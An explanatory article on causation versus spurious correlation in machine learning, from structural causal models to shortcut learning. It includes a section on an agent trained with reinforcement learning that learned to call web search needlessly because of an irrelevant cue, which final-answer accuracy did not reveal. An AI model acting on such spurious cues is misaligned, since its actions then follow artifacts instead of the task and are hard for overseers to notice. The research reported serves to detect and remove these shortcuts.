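# Spurious correlation and causal mechanism in machine learning models

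## What separates a correlation from a cause?

Two variables are correlated, in the broad sense of being statistically dependent, when learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. A variable X causes a variable Y when intervening to change X would change Y. The two relations often occur together, but either can hold without the other. For example, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) notes that the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not change the birth rate.

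A machine learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm tunes on a collection of examples until the program's outputs match the labels, the correct answers that come with the examples. The difference between correlation and cause matters here because any cue in the input that predicts the label helps the fit, whether or not it causes the label. A *spurious correlation* is a dependence between a cue and a label that does not come from the cue causing the label. A *causal mechanism* is the process by which some variables set the value of another, and it still operates when somebody changes those variables from outside.

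The part of the world that generated the data, including its weather, hospitals or photographers, is one causal system. The trained model, which uses arithmetic to turn an input into an answer, is a separate one. A cue that has no influence on the label in the world can still drive the model's answer. Researchers describe both systems with the same vocabulary, which they first developed for the world.

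### Structural causal models

The vocabulary goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it much of its present form. Its central object is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and possibly some noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill:

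- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

To turn the model into a graph, we draw an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y: changing X changes Y when all the other variables are held at some suitable values. "Direct" is relative to the chosen variables, since a more detailed model could always add a step between X and Y. The graph shows which variables depend on which, such as the flame on the gas level, but only the equations specify how. In general, each variable gets its value from an assignment Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the set of direct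 causes ("parents") of Xᵢ in the graph and Uᵢ is everything outside the model that also affects Xᵢ. A probability distribution over the U terms completes the model. The graphs here contain no loops.

Suppose a cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the knob and igniter are doing. We represent this intervention, which Pearl writes as do(flame = 1), by replacing the equation for the flame with flame = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change travels only along the arrows that leave the flame. Someone who saw a low flame on an ordinary evening would conclude that the knob was probably turned down. That inference doesn't work after an intervention, because the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

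### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three small patterns of arrows explain most of what follows. *Conditioning* on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a particular value.

| Pattern | Example | Outer two variables | Outer two, after conditioning on the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → M → Y | gas knob → flame → meat cooked | dependent | independent |
| Common cause, X ← M → Y | barometer ← air pressure → storm | dependent | independent |
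| Common effect, X → M ← Y | rare bird → photo kept ← good light | independent | dependent |

In the chain from knob to flame to meat, the knob predicts how the meat turns out, but someone who already knows how high the flame is learns nothing more from the knob. A falling barometer likewise predicts a storm only because low pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Among days with the same air pressure, the barometer's small errors are unrelated to the weather.

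Conditioning on a common effect creates a dependence instead of removing one, and people miss this more often. Suppose that 10% of a photographer's pictures show a rare bird and, independently, half have good light. An archive keeps a picture if it has a rare bird or good light. Inside the archive, every badly lit picture shows a rare bird, while only 10% of the well-lit ones do. Light and rarity are strongly dependent there, although neither influences the other. Long paths through a graph are built from these three pieces. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) gives the general rule that conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause blocks the path, while conditioning on a common effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens a closed path.

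A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two variables correlate. Selection bias is dependence that arises from conditioning on a common effect. It can affect an analyst who conditions on nothing, if whoever collected the data already conditioned on a common effect. Controlling for more variables is therefore not automatically safer, because it removes a spurious dependence when the variable is a confounder but creates one when the variable is a common effect.

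A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. If X raises Y along one path and lowers it by exactly the same amount along another, X and Y are independent. In linear models, such exact cancellation requires a coincidence among the coefficients, so many methods assume it does not occur, but some systems violate this assumption.

### Seeing a water background and setting one

A small model of bird photography shows how much observation and intervention can differ. A photo's habitat H is water or land, each with probability 0.5. The bird is a waterbird with probability 0.9 if the habitat is water and 0.1 if it is land. The background shows water with probability 0.95 if the habitat is water and 0.05 if it is land (for example, when there is a pond behind a field). Habitat affects both the bird type and the background, but neither of those directly affects the other.

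Take 2,000 photos in exactly these proportions. Of the 1,000 taken at water, 950 have a water background, and 855 of those show a waterbird. Of the 1,000 taken on land, 50 have a water background, and 5 of those show a waterbird. That makes 1,000 photos with a water background, 860 of them with a waterbird:

P(waterbird | water background) = 860 / 1,000 = 0.86

The same count gives 0.14 for photos with a land background. Someone who had only the photos could predict the bird very well from the background.

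For the intervention, replace the function that produces the background with the constant "water". In practice an editor pastes a lake into all 2,000 pictures. The birds stay as they were, 900 waterbirds from the water habitat and 100 from land:

P(waterbird | do(water background)) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

Pasting in a land background also gives 0.5, so the background has no effect on the bird. The whole gap between 0.86 and 0.14 comes from habitat.

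Nobody needs to edit a picture to find this out, provided that the photographers wrote down the habitat. *Adjustment* means computing the probability separately within each value of the confounder and then averaging, with weights equal to how common each value is overall. Among water-background photos, the share of waterbirds is 855/950 = 0.9 at water and 5/50 = 0.1 on land. So

P(waterbird | do(water background)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

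The ordinary conditional probability averages the same two numbers with different weights. Given a water background, the habitat is water with probability 0.95, so the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The weights differ because observing a water background makes a water habitat more likely, while setting the background leaves the habitat's probability unchanged. Adjustment corrects for this difference using only observed frequencies and the assumption that habitat is the only confounder.

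The example takes its theme from a real benchmark called Waterbirds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes how the benchmark's makers superimposed bird images from one collection on scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set balances all combinations of bird and background. The makers' pasting rule produces the correlation between bird and background that habitat produces in the toy model.

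### What observation leaves open

The adjustment worked because somebody supplied the causal graph, which data rarely come with. For the storks, there are at least three possible graphs: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something such as economic development affects both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same joint frequencies of storks and births, so a larger sample cannot distinguish between them.

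Recording more variables helps, but the data may still fit more than one causal graph. Suppose the arrows in the bird model formed a chain, background → habitat → bird. Let half the backgrounds show water, let the habitat be water with probability 0.95 when the background is water and 0.05 when it is land, and let the bird depend on habitat as before. Every combination of background, habitat and bird then appears exactly as often as under the common-cause graph. But in the chain, setting the background to water would change the habitat and through it the bird, so P(waterbird | do(water background)) would be 0.86. So the same 2,000 photos fit both the common-cause graph, where the answer is 0.5, and the chain, where it is 0.86. We can reject the chain only because we know from outside the photos that pasting a lake into a picture does not change the habitat where it was taken.

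A chain, the same chain reversed, and a common cause all imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among three variables, so one cannot tell them apart from the pattern. A common effect implies a different pattern, in which the outer variables are independent until one conditions on the middle one. No other loop-free graph over the three variables implies exactly this pattern. However, according to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other structures could also produce it if hidden common causes are allowed.

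A causal quantity is *identifiable* when the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. With the habitat recorded and the common-cause graph assumed, the effect of the background is identifiable and equals zero. If we remove both the habitat column and the assumption about the arrows, the effect is no longer identifiable, because the observed 0.86 could arise whether the background has no effect or is entirely responsible for it. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for such problems, makes the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions that a purely associational analysis does not need.

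The probabilities determine the causal graph if the order of the variables in time is known, no common cause is hidden, and a few technical conditions hold. An experiment is a more direct way to separate a correlation from a cause. When a coin flip decides which background goes into each picture, neither habitat nor photographer influences the choice, so any remaining dependence between background and bird cannot come from a confounder.

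### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining, and works through a medical case in which the answers at the three levels differ greatly. In an invented population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant people, and nobody else, develop hypertension. Doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with hypertension and seldom to others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest.

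Here, the association is between treatment and survival. Of the treated patients, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the untreated, so the drug looks very effective.

If health officials intervened and gave everyone the drug, survival would be 25%, compared with 40% if nobody took it, so the drug is harmful on average. Treated patients did well in the records largely because doctors were choosing to treat people with resistance.

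About 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment can measure this counterfactual directly, because it concerns particular people whose outcomes have already happened.

Even a perfect randomised trial can leave a counterfactual question unanswered, as a second pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In the first model, a treatment has no effect and half of all patients survive. In the second, the treatment saves the half who would otherwise have died and kills the half who would otherwise have lived. A patient who died after treatment would have died anyway under the first model, but would have lived without the treatment under the second. The trial can't distinguish the two models because both produce 50% survival in each arm.

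Such cases are common. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels almost never collapse into one another. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that complete knowledge at a lower level is enough to answer every question at a higher one is zero. The theorem is about answering all of those questions without further assumptions, so particular effects can still be identifiable, as in the bird example. Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* lists what is needed to answer questions at each level. Researchers can answer interventional questions by running randomised trials or by calculating from a suitable causal graph. For counterfactual questions, they need the structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

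### What a mechanism adds

X is a cause of Y if some outside change to X would change Y. The mechanism is the function through which X changes Y. Calling it a mechanism also implies that it gives the same result whether its inputs arose naturally or someone set them, and that it can be altered without altering the other functions in the causal model.

The bird model shows both. Suppose that photographers change their habits, so that the background shows water in 70% of the pictures taken at water and 30% of those taken on land. This changes the function for the background but not the function for the bird, where the probability of a waterbird is still 0.9 at water and 0.1 on land. The observed link between background and bird falls from 0.86 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That link is a by-product of the two mechanisms and the mix of habitats, not a mechanism itself, and changing any one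 of the three shifts it.

Schölkopf and colleagues give a real-world example using weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature may differ considerably between them. The probability of a temperature given an altitude should stay nearly the same, because it reflects the physics of how altitude affects temperature. The probability of an altitude given a temperature need not, since it depends on where each country placed its stations.

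In the 1940s, the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a causal system leaves the others unchanged. Herbert Simon took the true causal order to be the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Whether the parts of real systems can be changed separately, a property called modularity, is an empirical question. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that they generally can't, and changing one part of an economy or a cell does often disturb other parts. It is therefore worth checking whether a particular system is modular before describing it in terms of mechanisms.

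### Interventionism and the charge of circularity

The philosopher James Woodward has developed the link between causing and changing into a general account of causation, usually under the name of interventionism. On this account X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, in the background conditions of interest. The weight falls on what counts as an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions:

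- The intervention alone determines X, overriding its usual causes.
- The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- The intervention leaves the other causes of Y, those off the path through X, at the values they had.

Each condition rules out one way an experiment can mislead. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before setting the barometer dial by hand, the dial will still predict storms, because the pressure influences how the experimenter sets it. If patients recover because swallowing any pill encourages them, giving them the drug has affected their recovery by a route other than the drug itself. A natural event with the right causal history can take the place of human action. The claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides doesn't require anyone to be able to move the moon, because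 we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull were different.

Critics have long objected that such a definition is circular, because an intervention on X is itself something that causes X to change. Woodward accepts that interventionism does not reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. But the four conditions never mention whether X causes Y. They refer only to other causal facts, about the intervention and about the remaining causes of Y, and an experimenter can know those without knowing whether X causes Y. If that were impossible, nobody could ever learn about a cause by experiment. This reply seems right, but it means that every causal conclusion rests on some causal knowledge that the same experiment did not supply. Woodward (2015), in *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, defends the account as a contribution to method, not as a theory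 of what causation ultimately is.

### A few terms for neural networks

A neural network is a machine learning model that computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, typically by forming weighted sums and passing them through a simple non-linear function. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes at some internal point for a given input. For example, a network might take in a photo as pixel values, compute activations layer by layer, and output a probability for "waterbird". The network computes every number after the pixel values from earlier ones, so it is natural to read the computation itself as a causal graph, though that reading needs an argument.

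The *training loss* measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels in the training data, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A network that receives only the background of the bird photos has a loss of 0.69 if it outputs 0.5 every time, which is the correct value under do(). Its loss falls to 0.40 if it outputs 0.86 for water backgrounds and 0.14 for land. Training on these photos therefore pushes the network towards the observed association, even though the background has no effect on the bird.

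## What makes a cue spurious, and can a spurious cue still cause a model's output?

Real image classifiers have picked up cues like the water background in the bird photos. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists early cases, including a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo and one that identified wolves by the snow around them. A *shortcut* is a cue like these, which predicts the label in training and which the model uses instead of what its designers intended. Research on the problem goes under several names, including shortcut learning, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). Most of this work uses the word "spurious", which has at least three meanings.

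### Three meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine learning researchers rarely define it that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reason for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. In 126 (44%) the reason was that the correlation would not carry over to new data, in 104 (36%) that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it was harmful, and in 53 (18%) that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

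The definitions of "spurious" that are not about causation describe two problems. A link is *unstable* if it breaks in new settings, and *unintended* if the designers did not want the model to use it. Using these words for those problems reserves "spurious" for links that are not causal.

A link can have one of these faults without the others. A measles rash does not cause measles, but it predicts the disease well in most places, and a doctor would want a diagnostic model to use it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both tidal range and how bright the night is, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. The link is stable enough that moonlight could be used to predict tides.

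A causal link can also be unstable. Turning the knob on a gas grill causes the flame, but a model that learned this link from connected grills would fail in a showroom where no grill has gas. A causal link can also be unintended. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Enthusiasm then helps cause the votes, but a shop might still not want its model to favour a review for being positive.

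The three faults are easy to confuse because the link has all of them in the best-known failures. One model learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed slightly between hospitals and the rate of pneumonia also differed. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position would be related to pneumonia differently at a fourth hospital, and nobody wanted the model to use it.

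Whether a correlation is unstable depends on which new settings are considered. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every possible change in the data, and that researchers rarely specify the changes they care about. Whether a correlation is unintended depends on the task. For example, one photo in ImageNet, a standard image collection, shows an angler holding up a fish and is labeled "tench". The angler counts as irrelevant background only because the list of labels includes the fish but not anglers.

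Whether a cue causes the label depends only on the world's causal graph, but a non-causal cue isn't necessarily a bad one. A bird's species causes the shape of its bill, not the reverse. Most of the cues a bird expert uses are non-causal in this way, and a classifier that avoided them all would have almost nothing to work with.

### How a spurious link arises

Three arrangements of arrows produce a spurious link.

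| Origin | Graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | cue ← third variable → label | Books attract both warmer reviews and more "helpful" votes than clothes do |
| Label produces the cue | label → cue | Measles produces a rash |
| Selection | cue → kept in the data ← label | A dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews |

Veitch and colleagues give an example of selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. In that dataset, horror predicts a high score, even if horror films in general are no better than others. A small sample can also contain a correlation by chance, but such a correlation fades as the sample grows.

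The second arrangement is common in language data. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the second sentence to fit a given first sentence and label. When the label was "contradiction", they often used a word such as "not" or "never". Because the label influenced the workers' choice of words, a classifier can score well by looking for negation without comparing the two sentences.

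How a cue came to be linked to the label determines how the predictions of a model that ignores the cue should be distributed. Suppose a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and the reviewer's opinion produced the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that if changing the genre never changes the model's prediction, then predictions are independent of genre among reviews with the same true rating. Horror films may still get lower predictions overall if their true ratings are lower. With helpfulness votes, the text comes first and affects the votes. If only a common cause links sentiment to votes, with no selection, the predictions of a model that ignores sentiment must be independent of sentiment overall. Enforcing the wrong condition may discard useful information without stopping the model from relying on the cue. Even a model that satisfies the right condition can still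 rely on the cue, because each condition is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring it.

### The world's graph and the model's graph

None of these arrows describes what a trained model does. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish an object's true feature from the value fed into the program. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can feed in a different value. Within the program, the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside it.

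The network at the end of the last section receives only the background. The world's graph has no arrow from background to species. But pasting a lake over a field raises the network's probability for "waterbird" from 0.14 to 0.86, so the model's graph has an arrow from background to prediction. By the interventionist definition, the background is therefore a cause of the prediction, even though its correlation with the species is spurious.

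Conversely, an input can predict the output perfectly without affecting it. Janzing and colleagues use the program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ as an example. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half, so x₂ predicts the output exactly. But if an experimenter sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from the data, the average output stays at 0.5, because the program never uses x₂.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still had a nonzero importance score when they computed scores from observed correlations, because it correlates with the model's inputs, but its score was zero when they computed scores by setting inputs.

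In a second experiment, they took the activity levels of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero. Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can leave out genes that cause the response. The correlation-based scores were better at finding the 40 true causes because they spread credit over the genes that the model had dropped.

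Whether a cue causes the label and whether a model uses it are therefore separate questions, with four possible combinations of answers:

| | The model uses the cue | The model does not use the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **The cue causes the label** | A gene that affects the drug response and has a non-zero weight | A gene that affects the drug response but that the model dropped in favour of a correlated one |
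| **The cue does not cause the label** | The water background, for a network trained on whole photos that has learned to use it | The water background, for a network that receives only the bird, cut out of the photo |

An experiment on the world, such as putting a lake behind a bird and checking whether its species changes, shows whether a cue is spurious. To find out whether the cue causes the model's output, the experimenter has to change the cue in the model's input and see whether the output changes.

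### Testing what a model relies on

To test for reliance, one changes the cue, holds the rest of the input fixed, and compares the two outputs. This is much easier than an experiment on the world, because the experimenter controls the whole input and can run the same example twice. If nothing but the cue differs, then the cue caused any difference between the outputs. (Many language models, which are networks that write text, choose their words partly at random, so for them one compares averages over repeated runs.)

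Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to a cue Z if changing Z alone does not change its output. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been set to z and everything else left alone. Then f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) must be equal for any two values z and z′, ignoring cases of probability zero. In practice, a single pair with different outputs can be enough to show that f relies on Z, but even a thousand pairs with equal outputs only make reliance less likely.

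These tests can reveal causes that few people would guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes misstated the range of a function. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so by at least 50 percentage points. Other edits that had seemed promising changed the rate of the behaviour being studied by at most 15 points, so a plausible explanation of a model's behaviour still needs testing.

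The same edits can also weaken a shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that runs a model on several versions of an input, each with a different value of the shortcut, and combines the predictions. For the background-only network, a simple average of the predictions on the water and land versions would be (0.86 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.5 for every photo, which is the correct value under do(). The method needs a known shortcut, and its theory assumes an editor that changes the shortcut accurately.

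One objection to tests that break the usual links between inputs is that they can produce inputs that never occur in reality, such as a patient with one person's waist measurement and another's weight. The outputs on such inputs show how the model computes its answer, but they may be poor evidence of how often the cue matters in use.

### Edits that change more than the cue

One can change a single number in a numerical input, but a cue such as sentiment or politeness has no single place in a text. Changing it requires rewriting the passage, which usually changes other things too.

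*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers had a language model rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as sentiment, but the rewriter also corrected typos and altered tone or length. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point to the score and correct spelling adds 0.5. Rewriting a negative, badly spelled review as a positive, correctly spelled one raises the score by 1.5, and a researcher who credited all of it to sentiment would overestimate sentiment's effect by 0.5 points.

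Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite turns the positive version back into a negative one but keeps the corrected spelling. The difference in score between the two rewrites is then 1, the correct value. The correction works if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the target attribute. It would fail if the rewriter fixed typos only when making a review positive.

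Some models change their answers after almost any edit, so a changed answer after a gender swap isn't enough to show gender bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they retested the effects of gender and writing style from an earlier medical study against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The same procedure did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

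The gender swap caused the changed answers in the exam questions, but the experiment cannot establish that the model was responding to gender rather than to a change in wording generally. The share of changed answers could also hide a small effect of gender, because it misses shifts such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

Editing a text also differs from changing the world that produced it. If a patient had been of a different gender, other parts of the medical record might have been different too. *LIBERTy* (2026) reports that explanations based on edits by language models perform well when judged against human edits, but fail when judged against text regenerated from a known causal model. Both people and language models make the smallest change that seems to fit. A small edit is the right comparison for testing reliance on a cue by itself, because the rest of the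 text should stay the same. Predicting how a model's outputs would differ between actual groups of patients requires the regenerated text.

### Artifacts in the data and artifacts in use

The test can show how many of the spurious links in a dataset end up in a model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this for MNLI with two small language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), trained to classify the sentence pairs. A larger language model read 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a sentence pair. The researchers discarded faulty and duplicate patterns, then kept the ten that best predicted a label on two separate parts of the data.

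They then had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a small threshold and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. Five of the patterns show the range. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

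| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Mean drop after removal (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | used | used |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | used | not used |
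| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | used | not used |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The last row is weak evidence for the claim Ravuru and Srivastava draw from it, that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the mean drop of 7.4 points is well above their threshold of 3, so the pattern probably failed their test because there were too few examples. Better evidence is that three patterns BERT used had effects below the threshold in every RoBERTa run. Both models learned from the same data, so the data alone cannot determine which patterns a model uses.

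A check on film reviews gave a different result. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predicted the label strongly, with average odds ratios of about 5, but the check found that BERT used none of the five patterns tested on one collection and none of the eight on another. An edit that preserves the label has to express the same sentiment in some other way, so this shows only that BERT does not depend on those particular words. It may still use other sentiment words. The edits moved the predictions by less than one point on average, which is reassuring about the method because it shows that rewording alone was not enough to produce an effect, at least on this task.

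The MNLI edits are also meant to preserve the correct label. Deleting "not" would usually change that label, so the editor has to remove the negation word while keeping the contradiction. The test therefore measures the effect of surface wording with the meaning held fixed. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed, and that they removed patterns together when several occurred in the same example, so each measured drop is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes.

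### Agents that call a tool for the wrong reason

A shortcut can also affect a step on the way to an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that could search the web and run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which Python helps. In each experiment, the researchers attached a cue to one of the two groups. One cue for the factual questions was a line that looked like a web index label but contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

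They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agent trained with the web-index line searched the web in 40.1% of cases when the line was present and 0.9% when it was absent, an increase of 39.2 points. On a harder set, the increase was 19.9 points. An agent trained without the cue showed increases of less than 2 points, so the effect came from training with the cue. The effect was hard to see in the final answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

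Some cues had little effect. When the researchers attached Python-like tags to the maths problems, the agent did not start running much more Python on factual questions. They attribute this to the agent's limited competence at maths. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths problems, so it never learned a reliable habit of using Python that a tag could trigger. The cue's meaning also mattered, since the same Python-like tags attached to factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. The role of competence is less certain than that of meaning, because the agent learned only one of the two tasks and the tasks also differ in other ways.

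The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. One of the cues was an instruction about how to format the answer. When all the training questions with this instruction were factual, it raised searching on the harder maths set by 21.7 points. When 80% were factual, the increase was 11.7 points, and at 70% it was zero. Each level had only one training run, so the exact threshold could easily be different in another run. Subtracting half a point of reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary brought the increase close to zero for every search cue, without reducing accuracy.

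### Where a shortcut sits in a network

Changing the input can show that a model uses a cue, but not which parts of the network are involved. To look for these parts, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied the data on which each part was trained. They used three image tasks: everyday objects with a faint digit in the corner that revealed the class, the Waterbirds photos, and celebrity portraits selected so that gender predicted hair colour. In the strongest version of the last two, only about one image in 256 broke the pattern.

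The researchers divided each of four types of network into six consecutive blocks, then trained some blocks on the skewed images and the others on clean images, in which the cue predicted nothing. They tested all the networks on clean images. On the birds, a ResNet-18, a common image network, had an error rate of 2.1% when all its blocks were trained on clean images and 18.2% when all were trained on skewed ones. The researchers wanted to know how much of this excess error each block accounted for.

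They measured two contributions. *Encoding* is the part of the excess error that disappears when one block trains on clean images and the others train on skewed ones, and it measures how much the block makes the cue available to the rest of the network. *Forgetting* is the error that appears when one block trains on skewed images and the others train on clean ones, and it measures how much the block loses the features that a clean model would use.

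No single block accounted for the whole excess by either measure. In the watermark task, the largest encoding share for one block was 76%, and no block had a forgetting share above about 10%. The shares also did not add up to 100%. For ResNet-18, the encoding shares totaled 144%, which means that the blocks interact and the excess cannot be divided among them.

When Tsoy and Konstantinov instead added blocks one at a time from the input onwards, encoding mostly came before forgetting. The location of encoding depended on the cue, as one type of network encoded the watermark mainly in its second and third blocks, while all four types encoded gender mainly in the fifth. The final layer contributed 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the three tasks, so if only that layer trains on clean images, at least two thirds of the excess error goes away. For ResNet-18 on the birds, the error would fall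 from 18.2% to about 7% even though every earlier block had trained on the skewed photos, so those blocks must still have carried a good deal of information about the bird itself.

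## Do predictors built on causes hold up better in new settings?

A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the shortcut's link to the label breaks. One proposed remedy is to predict the label only from its causes, because a causal mechanism should still hold after many changes that break other links. Statisticians have proved a version of this claim. On real data, however, models that use every available feature have usually been more accurate, even in settings their training data did not cover.

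### The worst-case guarantee

A *domain* is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one state. A relation is *invariant* if it is the same in every domain. If the mechanism that produces a label Y stays the same, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is invariant, no matter how much the causes vary. In the weather-station example, the distribution of temperature given altitude was close to invariant.

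The causal predictor outputs the average value of Y given its direct causes PA, so f_causal = E[Y | PA]. Under the assumptions below, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error:

f_causal ∈ argmin_f sup_Q E_Q[(Y − f(X))²]

Here X stands for all the recorded features, and Q ranges over the distributions that interventions on those features can produce. For each predictor f, the supremum ("sup") is its mean squared error in the domain where it does worst. The formula states that f_causal is among the predictors for which this number is smallest. It rests on three assumptions:

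- The recorded features include every direct cause of Y. Whatever else affects Y must be noise that is independent of those causes.
- The mechanism for Y is unchanged, meaning that both the function and the noise distribution are the same in every domain.
- A new domain differs from the old ones only through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large.

To sketch the proof, suppose Y is a function of its causes plus noise with variance σ². The causal predictor's error is then σ² in every domain, because only the noise is left. In a domain where someone sets all the other features by coin flips, those features contain no information about Y, so no predictor can have an error below σ². Every predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least σ², which the causal predictor achieves.

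Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a more general version. It applies to any set of features, causal or not, as long as the label's distribution given those features is the same in every domain. Researchers can test whether this is true across the training domains, but they have to assume it for the new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen domain without an assumption of this type.

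Hidden confounding weakens the guarantee but does not always eliminate it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the causal function still has the lowest worst-case error if the possible interventions remove the confounding. In linear models, this also holds if the interventions can spread the features without limit in every direction. For milder interventions, another function may do better, but its distance from the causal function has a bound that depends on the strength of the confounding.

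### What the guarantee costs

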